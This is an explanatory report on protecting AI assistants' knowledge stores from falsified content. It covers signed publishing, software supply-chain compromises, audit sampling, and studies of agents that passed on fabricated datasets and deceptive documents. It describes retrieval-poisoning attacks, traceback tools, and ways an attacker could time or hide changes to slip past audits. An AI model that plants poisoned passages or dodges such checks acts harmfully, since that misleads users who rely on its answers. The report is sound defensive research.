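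The office could also sign a false date, for example to make the 10-day limit apply to last year's fines. TAF verifies that the date is the one the publisher signed, but it doesn't check whether that date is correct.

It's harder for the office to change past records undetected. If it deletes the 30-day version from its archive, a new user's copy will pass every check, but anyone who downloaded the earlier version will get an error at the next update. An assistant that keeps its own verified copy of that version would get the error too.

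Libraries can also act as witnesses to what a publisher issued. *Building Networks of Trust for Legal Preservation with TAF* (Nikolić, Vaderna and colleagues, 2026) describes the first library to take part, the National Indian Law Library, which checks and copies the laws of five tribal governments every 24 hours and signs a record of each version it receives. If a publisher later denies having issued a version, other institutions can compare their records. The library would have no record of a version that the publisher issued and erased between two daily checks.

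The libraries record what a publisher issued and don't vote on which version is right. Nikolić and colleagues rejected voting because a government might pressure many institutions at once, and a single foreign library could then have the only authentic copy. They have no procedure yet for settling a dispute between records. Even when all the records agree, they show only that the office published the 10-day limit on a certain date. The council's minutes would show that nobody voted for it, but TAF doesn't cover the minutes.

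US law on electronic publishing has a similar limit. More than 20 states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act, which requires official publishers to authenticate and preserve electronic legal material and keep it available to the public. *The Future of Online Legal Materials* (BLS Library Blog, 2013) explains that a state that publishes such material only electronically must designate that version as official, and that the act prescribes no particular technology.

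Under the act, a publisher authenticates a document by giving readers a way to check that their copy matches the official record it published. Courts then presume that the copy is accurate, and anyone who disputes its authenticity has to prove their case. The forged amendment would pass this check because the publisher's own record contains it. A resident who lost the protection of the real deadline would need evidence from the council to challenge the amendment.

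### Four failures with valid credentials

In 2020, SolarWinds, a US company that makes network management software, sent its customers updates that contained a back door. Attackers had inserted it while the company's systems were building the program, so SolarWinds signed the result as its own. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December, about nine months after the first affected release, while investigating a theft from its own network. Comparing the updates with an independent build from clean source code might have exposed the change much earlier.

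A maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program included in most Linux systems, added a back door to it without needing to break in. This person, using the name Jia Tan, had spent about two years making useful contributions and had become one of the program's maintainers before releasing the compromised version in February 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door about five weeks later because logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. Part of the back door was in the release file but missing from the public source code, so comparing the two would have revealed the difference. A maintainer could pass that comparison by putting the whole back door in the public source code, though anyone who read the code closely might then find it.

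Nikon (2025) announced a service on 27 August 2025 that added C2PA credentials to pictures from its Z6III camera. Adam Horshack, a photographer, soon found by testing the camera that its multiple exposure mode would sign a picture it had not taken. He later obtained valid credentials for an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon confirmed the flaw on 4 September, suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued for it. The failure was in the camera; nobody had stolen a key, and the signatures were mathematically sound.

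Within six minutes on 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a group of software libraries distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The malicious versions searched developers' machines for passwords and keys. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, confirms that the attacker published them under TanStack's legitimate publishing identity.

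The attacker submitted a proposed change from outside the project. TanStack's automated checks ran the code in that proposal and left contaminated files in a shared cache, where later jobs could reuse them. The real release process then loaded those files, and the malicious code took a temporary publishing credential from the computer's memory. The resulting attestations listed the correct repository, release process and build service, so a user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong.

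The packages' attestations were cryptographically valid, but SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) disputes several reports that they met SLSA Build Level 3. npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, and the build platform lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires. A platform that met Level 3 would have prevented the contaminated cache from reaching the release. SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending the framework, but their explanation fits the attack, which depended on one build contaminating another and on malicious code reaching a signing credential.

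Level 3 would still require trust. On GitHub, which TanStack used, developers currently reach that level by handing the build to a shared process that someone else maintains. SLSA acknowledges that whoever controls that process then becomes the person to trust.

TanStack had no internal alert and learned of the attack from outside researchers, who noticed the malicious packages within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malicious code had accidentally broken the project's tests, and TanStack acknowledged that the attack could otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. Both release jobs were recorded as failed, yet packages appeared on npm while the jobs were running. An automatic alert for that combination would have caught the attack within minutes, but ordinary SLSA verification tools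 don't check whether the job succeeded.

Even 20 minutes was long enough for the attack to cause damage. It reached Grafana Labs, a maker of monitoring software, the same day, and outside investigators started searching the company's logs on 1 June. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the investigators found no evidence of tampering in the code the company delivers to users.

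Nobody discovered these four cases through an invalid signature. FireEye was investigating a theft, Freund noticed a delay, Horshack experimented with a camera, and the TanStack attacker broke some tests. Malicious software has to do something, which gives people a chance to notice it. A benefit page that gives $993 doesn't slow anything down or break a test, so a false figure could easily last longer than these back doors did.

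### Withdrawing trust after a failure

A publisher that discovers a stolen key or a faulty signing device can revoke the key or certificate, announcing that nobody should rely on it any more. This only helps readers whose software checks for revocation. After Nikon revoked its certificates, common C2PA checking tools still accepted the false images because they didn't check for revocation by default. When Horshack turned that check on, they correctly rejected his images. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that some checking websites still accepted the falsified pictures.

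Revocation also affects honest material. Nikon's customers lost the credentials on their genuine photographs along with the false ones. A trusted timestamp can limit this loss. If a thief steals a key on 1 June, signatures that an independent service timestamped in May can remain valid, and the thief can't backdate new ones. This depends on knowing when the trouble began. The trouble with Nikon's service began at launch, but corruption in an office may have no clear start date.

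False content can remain in circulation after the key that signed it is revoked. Npm generally doesn't let maintainers remove a package version that other packages depend on, so TanStack marked the malicious versions as unsafe and asked npm's security team to remove the files. The operator of a knowledge store should record the signer and version with every passage and remembered statement, as the integrity labels for agents' memories do with outside documents. Otherwise, when a publisher revokes a key, nobody can find the passages signed with it.

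Staying with an older version protects users from a bad update if the older version really is good. As a temporary measure, the TanStack advisory recommended keeping to versions published before the attack. Software can often wait a few weeks for an update, but an assistant that waits that long after a change in the law will give people the old rule.

### Adoption in 2026

The available protection varies between fields, and software is furthest ahead. npm can attach signed provenance to packages, and the latest version of SLSA adds records of who reviewed a change to the source code. An operator can require both the review records and the build record, which would make it harder for one dishonest maintainer to act alone.

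In May 2026, Canon began introducing a C2PA system for news photographs, starting with news organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). The system supports two camera models and provides certificates, trusted timestamps and a way to verify a picture's history. Nikon's experience suggests that the newsroom's checking software needs as much attention as the camera.

Fourteen US jurisdictions use TAF, including Washington, D.C. and eight tribal governments. They are a small share of the bodies that issue rules, and don't include the federal agencies behind most of the figures in this account. While reviewing decades of material before signing it, some publishers found missing paragraphs and wrong numbering that dated back to the 1970s. Without that review, the errors would have received valid signatures.

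Ordinary web pages mostly have no comparable record that an AI agent could check. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new page format for agents, with a signed history and a label showing one of four levels of human supervision. The proposal is aimed mainly at AI-written pages that other AI systems use as sources. The label could help an agent prefer pages that a person had reviewed, but a compromised publisher could give a false page the highest level and sign the label too.

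## Auditing against evidence outside the store

An audit compares items in the knowledge store with evidence that a compromised publisher can't change. For example, a compromised benefits agency can sign the false $993 figure, enter it in a public log and copy it to every page it runs, but it can't change the deposits that have already reached claimants' bank accounts.

Evidence from outside the store can be a measurement, an original record, confirmation from the issuing authority through another channel, or the result of acting on the claim. To check the benefit rate, an auditor could look at bank deposits, read an archive's copy of the decision that set the rate, phone an official whose number the operator wrote down before the page changed, or wait for a new claimant's first payment.

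### Choosing the evidence

The best outside check depends on who may have falsified the page. If a thief has the web editor's password, a phone call to the agency will probably expose the false figure, because the staff know the real one. If the agency's managers ordered the change, whoever answers may repeat the false figure. The auditor also shouldn't take the phone number from the same page, since scammers have planted false numbers on official websites.

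The evidence has to be precise enough to separate the true figure from the false one. The two rates differ by about 5%, so a survey of claimants who remember their payments to within 10% wouldn't show which rate is correct. The evidence also has to cover the right period, because last year's deposits can't confirm this year's rate.

To check a norm, the auditor should start with the record of its adoption, because people may already be following the false rule. If someone tests the forged Notice 12 by missing one appointment, the agency may well suspend the payments, which would make the forgery look genuine.

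| Claim | Useful evidence | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agency pays $993 a month (fact) | Deposits in claimants' accounts | The deposits are from before the change |
| The agency owes $993 a month (norm) | Another body's copy of the decision | Someone altered the decision before that body received it |
| This phone number reaches the agency (fact) | A call to the agency on a number from an old letter | The person who answers is part of the fraud |
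| One missed appointment suspends payments (norm) | The claimants' panel's own minutes | The panel's secretary is working with the attacker |

### How many items to check

Suppose f is the share of false items in the store and an auditor checks n items at random. If every check is reliable, the audit fails only when all n items are honest, so the probability of catching at least one false item is

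1 − (1 − f)^n

If 0.1% of the items are false, it takes about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. When the share of false items, f, is small, the number of checks needed is about 3/f. The size of the store hardly matters, so 3,000 checks would also be enough for ten million items with the same share of false ones.

The formula assumes the auditor may draw the same item twice, which matters only when the audit covers much of the store. The table shows the number of checks needed for 95% confidence in a store of 100,000 items.

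| False items | By the formula | If the auditor never repeats an item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 3,000 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 30,000 | about 26,000 |
| 1 | about 300,000 | 95,000 |

If one item in a store of 100,000 is false, checking n different items finds it with probability n/100,000. A 95% chance of finding it therefore requires 95,000 checks, which would take one person about nine years at ten minutes per check. A few trusted checks can help an operator decide which large group of sources to believe, but to catch one altered figure, the operator has to check that figure.

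An auditor who finds no false passages in 3,000 checks can be 95% confident only that less than about 0.1% of the store is false. In a store of 700,000 passages, almost 700 could still be false. If a check catches a false passage only 60% of the time, the auditor needs about 5,000 checks for the same confidence.

### Choosing items by risk

An auditor can save most of this work by guessing which items an attacker would falsify. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 items give an amount, a deadline or an account number that people act on. If the one false item is among them, checking 1,900 of them at random will find it with 95% probability.

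Recent changes are also worth checking. If the auditor has already verified the whole store and 500 items have changed since, any new falsehood must be among those 500. Items that depend on one publisher also deserve priority, because comparing sources can't catch a false one. If 800 of the 2,000 items that people act on have only one origin, checking 760 of them gives the same confidence.

An attacker who knows which of these rules the auditor uses can exploit the items it leaves unchecked. If the auditor concentrates on recent changes, the attacker can publish the false figure on a day with hundreds of legitimate updates, hoping that the auditor will check only some of them. If the auditor concentrates on items with a single publisher, the attacker can get another website to repeat the figure, which works unless the auditor counts origins rather than websites. The attacker might also restore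 the true figure when an audit is due, so the auditor should check the copy that the assistant read as well as the live page.

Even so, concentrating checks on the most harmful items can be the right choice against an informed attacker. Suppose an undetected falsehood is worth 10 units to the attacker in any of the 2,000 high-harm items and 1 unit anywhere else, and a detected one is worth nothing. The attacker knows the auditor's sampling rule but not which items will be drawn. If the auditor makes all 1,000 checks in the high-harm group, a falsehood there has a 50% chance of escaping, so the attacker can expect 5 units from it, still more than the 1 unit available elsewhere. Moving checks to the other items would therefore only help the attacker.

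At 1,800 checks, the chance of escape in the high-harm group falls to 10% and both targets are worth 1 unit. Beyond that, the auditor should start checking ordinary items too. In practice, nobody knows exactly what an attacker values, and if the auditor checks only the high-harm group, a harmful item mislabeled as ordinary would never be audited. Checking a small random sample of ordinary items is a sensible way to test the labels.

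### Agents that check what they read

Checking by hand is slow, so Schlichtkrull argued in October 2025 that AI agents should fact-check the documents they retrieve. The agent would first choose which claims to check, prioritizing those that could do the most harm. It would then search for evidence, assess the source's reliability, decide whether to believe the claim and explain the decision to the user.

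He also recommends searching existing fact-checks, because false claims often recur. A search could help with a familiar hoax but not with a benefit rate that someone changed this morning.

Schlichtkrull repeated his test of 60 deceptive documents to see whether outside evidence would help, adding a sentence that refuted the document, a critical note about its source, or both. The table gives the share of documents that four of the 19 models still passed on to the user.

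| Model | No added evidence | Refutation | Warning about the source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65% | 33% | 7% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 43% | 12% | 0% |
| Command R+ | 98% | 77% | 38% | 32% |

The warning about the source worked better than the refutation for all 19 models. This is a problem for detecting a compromised publisher, because an honest background check on a benefits agency would show that the source is reputable. The agent would then have only the refutation, and many models passed along a third or more of the documents even when they had one.

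Schlichtkrull supplied all of this evidence, so the agents didn't have to find it. He notes that the best automated fact-checkers correctly verified only 60% to 65% of real claims, a result from 2024 that may be out of date. Every document in the test was deceptive, so the results don't show how often a mistaken warning would make a model reject an honest document.

### A test with fabricated research data

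In the July 2026 preprint *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested agents that had to find their own evidence. They took real datasets on hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility, traffic stops in Philadelphia, self-driving cars, and motivation after using generative AI. They made two false versions of each, one that contradicted the original finding and one that exaggerated it, and added misleading descriptions.

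They stored the false data in private repositories on four data platforms and altered the platforms' responses so that the repositories looked public to the agents. Three agents then researched the topics: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). The requests never mentioned a dataset, and the researcher who wrote them did not help falsify the data.

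In 450 runs, the agents downloaded the false data 84% of the time. In almost half of the runs, they presented the false result without any caveat. They flagged the data in only 6% of runs, and usually blamed poor methods rather than manipulation. Asking for a more critical analysis reduced false conclusions, largely because the agents downloaded the false dataset less often. It didn't reliably improve detection.

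Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences. One told the agent to act as an honest and critical scientist. The other added an audit with five checks:

- whether credible papers use the dataset
- whether it has downloads, stars or other signs of use
- whether its numbers contain obvious anomalies
- whether it agrees with related datasets
- whether someone may have manipulated it on purpose

They ran each condition 150 times, including a new baseline with neither defence.

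| Share of runs in which the agent | Baseline | Scientist instructions | Instructions and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the false data | 86% | 81% | 40% |
| Reported false results, with or without caveats | 77% | 55% | 9% |
| Flagged the false data | 8% | 31% | 77% |

The audit greatly reduced the attack's success, but the preprint's claim of a reduction to zero counts only false results reported without caveats. Agents still reported some false results in 13 of the 150 audited runs and used the false data in 60. The audit also advised against using an honest dataset in three cases, which the researchers report as a false positive rate of 2%. That is a share of runs, and a run could involve several honest datasets, so an operator can't use it to predict the number of false alarms in a large store.

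Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest predictor that an agent would rate the false data as high-risk, followed by statistical anomalies. The agents based that rating on the five checks, so the ranking shows how heavily they weighted each check, which may not match how accurate it is.

The false datasets came from unknown accounts and had no associated papers. A compromised research institute would have both papers and downloads, so those two checks would count in its favour. Comparing its data with related data would still be useful if somebody else had measured the same thing. The invented rows in the Philadelphia traffic stop data covered mid-2018 to 2024, after the original data ended, so the original couldn't contradict them. Earlier data couldn't contradict a newly announced benefit rate either.

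### When the checker shares the error

An agent that checks the $993 figure by searching the web may find an advice site that copied the figure from the agency. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers can also plant false evidence where fact-checkers look. An operator can reduce this risk by choosing the checker's sources in advance and excluding any that get their figure from the publisher under audit.

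A false source can also lead the checker to distrust the honest evidence. In experiments by Gyevnár and colleagues, some agents repeated criticism of the original dataset from the false description. One claimed that the false dataset belonged to a pre-registered study, although its description contained no such claim. Retrieving more material didn't always help these agents, because they had no reliable way to decide which dataset to believe.

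If the same model writes an answer and checks it, one mistaken belief can affect both steps. Using different models helps when they make different mistakes. With the five-check audit, the three agents only weakly agreed on which runs to flag. Flagging a dataset when at least one agent did raised detection from 77% to 96%. If the agents had missed datasets independently, the figure would have been about 99%, so they shared few blind spots in this test. This rule would probably also increase false alarms, but the preprint doesn't measure the combined false-alarm rate.

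Several models that read the same false record still have only one source of evidence. The agents that searched the source code as well as the falsified graph did better because the code was new evidence. An operator with a limited budget should therefore usually pay for another independent source before paying for another model.

### From a wrong answer to the passage behind it

Some audits start with a complaint. Suppose an assistant tells a claimant to expect $993, but the claimant receives $943 and presses the feedback button. The operator then has to find the passages that produced the answer.

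*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this called RAGForensics. It retrieves the five passages closest to the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets aside the passages that do and retrieves again, until it has found five that don't.

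In tests of three attacks on each of three question collections, with 50 wrong answers per combination, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. In a further test, the attacker added a sentence to each poisoned passage claiming that the passage supported the correct answer, and RAGForensics missed at most 2.3% of them.

The operator then asks the question again without the flagged passages. If the same wrong answer comes back, the researchers attribute it to the model. This helps avoid blaming the model for a planted document, but only if the tool has found every passage responsible.

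*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGOrigin, a later tool from largely the same research group. It is designed to look beyond the first few passages, since others could cause the same error once those are removed. RAGOrigin sorts the store by similarity to the question and has the model answer from one batch of passages at a time. It stops when at least half of the batches no longer produce the wrong answer.

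RAGOrigin then gives each passage in those batches a score:

score = (similarity to the question + how well the passage predicts the question + how well it predicts the wrong answer) / 3

The three measures are first put on a common scale. An algorithm then divides the scores into two groups and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. It always produces two groups, so the operator needs a separate test of whether poisoning was involved.

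Across nine attacks and five collections, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean passages and missed fewer than 1% of poisoned ones. On two of those collections, the older tool RAGForensics missed 54% to 87% of the poisoned passages from the four attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. On the same two collections, it missed at most 1% of those from the five attacks that plant a false answer, so it remains a reasonable choice for detecting false facts.

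Tracing with RAGOrigin took about two seconds per complaint on a machine with eight specialized processors, and model fees came to at most $0.0004. But both tools were tested on texts that attackers had written to match particular questions, usually five per question. Changing one digit on an official page doesn't make it match a question any better. RAGOrigin could still detect that the page leads to the wrong answer, though these tests don't show how reliably.

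Neither tool checks whether the reported answer is wrong, and both studies assume that users report honestly. An attacker could report the correct answer, $943, as wrong and get the operator to remove legitimate passages. The operator should therefore compare the reported answer with outside evidence before removing anything.

Removing a whole passage may also discard useful information, such as the eligibility rules around a false rate. In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) present RAGCharacter, which tries to find the exact words responsible for an answer. It hides one passage at a time and has the model answer again, then does the same with sentences and phrases until it has isolated a short piece of text. By default it hides at most three pieces, so it would probably struggle if the agency had put $993 in all five retrieved passages.

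### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

This replay is possible only if the operator saved the right records when the assistant gave the answer. If the agency has since restored $943, its page will look correct and the complaint will look mistaken. RAGCharacter needs four records for each answer:

- the list of retrieved passages, with identifiers
- the exact text that went into the prompt
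- the full prompt and the model's answer
- the position of each passage in the prompt

The operator should also save the model's version and settings, because a newer model might answer differently. The operator needs a passage's source, signer and version to trace it to its publisher. These logs contain people's questions about their benefits, so the operator has to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

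With these records, the operator can compare the stored passage with the version the publisher issued. If they differ, someone altered the passage in transit or in the store. If they match and outside evidence shows the figure is false, the publisher issued it that way, although it may have been an honest mistake.

The next step is to audit the publisher's other items, which are now more likely to be false than the rest of the store. If the publisher supplied 400 items and 5% (20) of them are false, about 60 random checks would find at least one more with 95% probability. To find all 20, the operator would have to check nearly everything the publisher supplied, perhaps starting with changes made through the same login.

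### Withdrawing what came from the publisher

Correcting the page doesn't correct what the assistant has already derived from it. The assistant may have stored the monthly rate of $993, calculated a yearly income of $11,916 and passed that total to another agent, which used it in an application. A search for "$993" would find the stored rate but miss the total and the application.

The operator therefore needs a record of where each item came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, concludes that recovery requires a graph of the dependencies among evidence, tools, memories and actions. In its example, when an agent has taken a value from untrusted web content, the system should trace the source, remove the value, ask for confirmation and keep the same content out of memory.

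The operator can follow the links forward from the false page to find everything that may need correction, but deleting all of it would be wasteful. If a summary used twenty pages and one was false, the operator can regenerate the summary from the other nineteen and the corrected page. An item with enough independent support can stay. Nobody can take back an application that has already been filed, so the operator has to tell the claimant and help correct it.

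Keeping these links intact is difficult because a document passes through many steps before it becomes an answer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends preserving provenance through all of them, from ingestion to the final answer. It also lists proving that a system has deleted a memory as an open problem. *From Agent Traces to Trust* raises the question of whether an operator can remove a poisoned memory without losing the evidence that investigators need. The operator could move the memory to a sealed archive that the assistant can't search, but would still need to find any copies elsewhere.

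### When to audit

The timing of an audit determines how much work it takes and how long a falsehood can last. The table assumes a store of 100,000 items, 500 changes a month and reliable checks.

| Audit | Checks per month | How long a falsehood lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic, whole store every month | 100,000 | 15 days on average, a month at most |
| Periodic, a new random tenth every month | 10,000 | 9.5 months on average, with no fixed limit |
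| Triggered by complaints | One for each complaint | Until somebody notices and reports it |
| Continuous, every change before use | 500 | The false change never reaches users |

An auditor who checks a different tenth of the stored items each month, in a fixed order, reaches every item within ten months. If the attacker doesn't know the order, this cuts the average time before an altered item is checked to five months. An attacker who knows the order can alter an item just after the auditor checks it, so that it isn't checked again for nearly ten months.

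Triggered audits take little work because they rely on users to find errors, but users have to receive wrong answers first. If one misinformed user in a hundred complains, the first complaint comes after about 100 wrong answers on average. Many users will never find out, especially if the false figure makes them give up on a benefit they could have claimed.

Continuous audits are by far the best option in the table, but they don't find falsehoods that were in the store before the audits began. They also delay legitimate updates. If verifying a new rate takes two days, the assistant must meanwhile give the old rate, give the new one with a warning, or decline to answer. This delay is a minor problem when the publisher announces a rate weeks before it applies.

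Urgent claims leave less time to check. After a disaster, people may want to donate before any reliable evidence about a new charity appears online. In Schlichtkrull's test without added evidence, the 19 models passed along 99.5% of the deceptive charity documents on average. An agent that can make payments should leave such a donation to the user until someone has confirmed who runs the charity.
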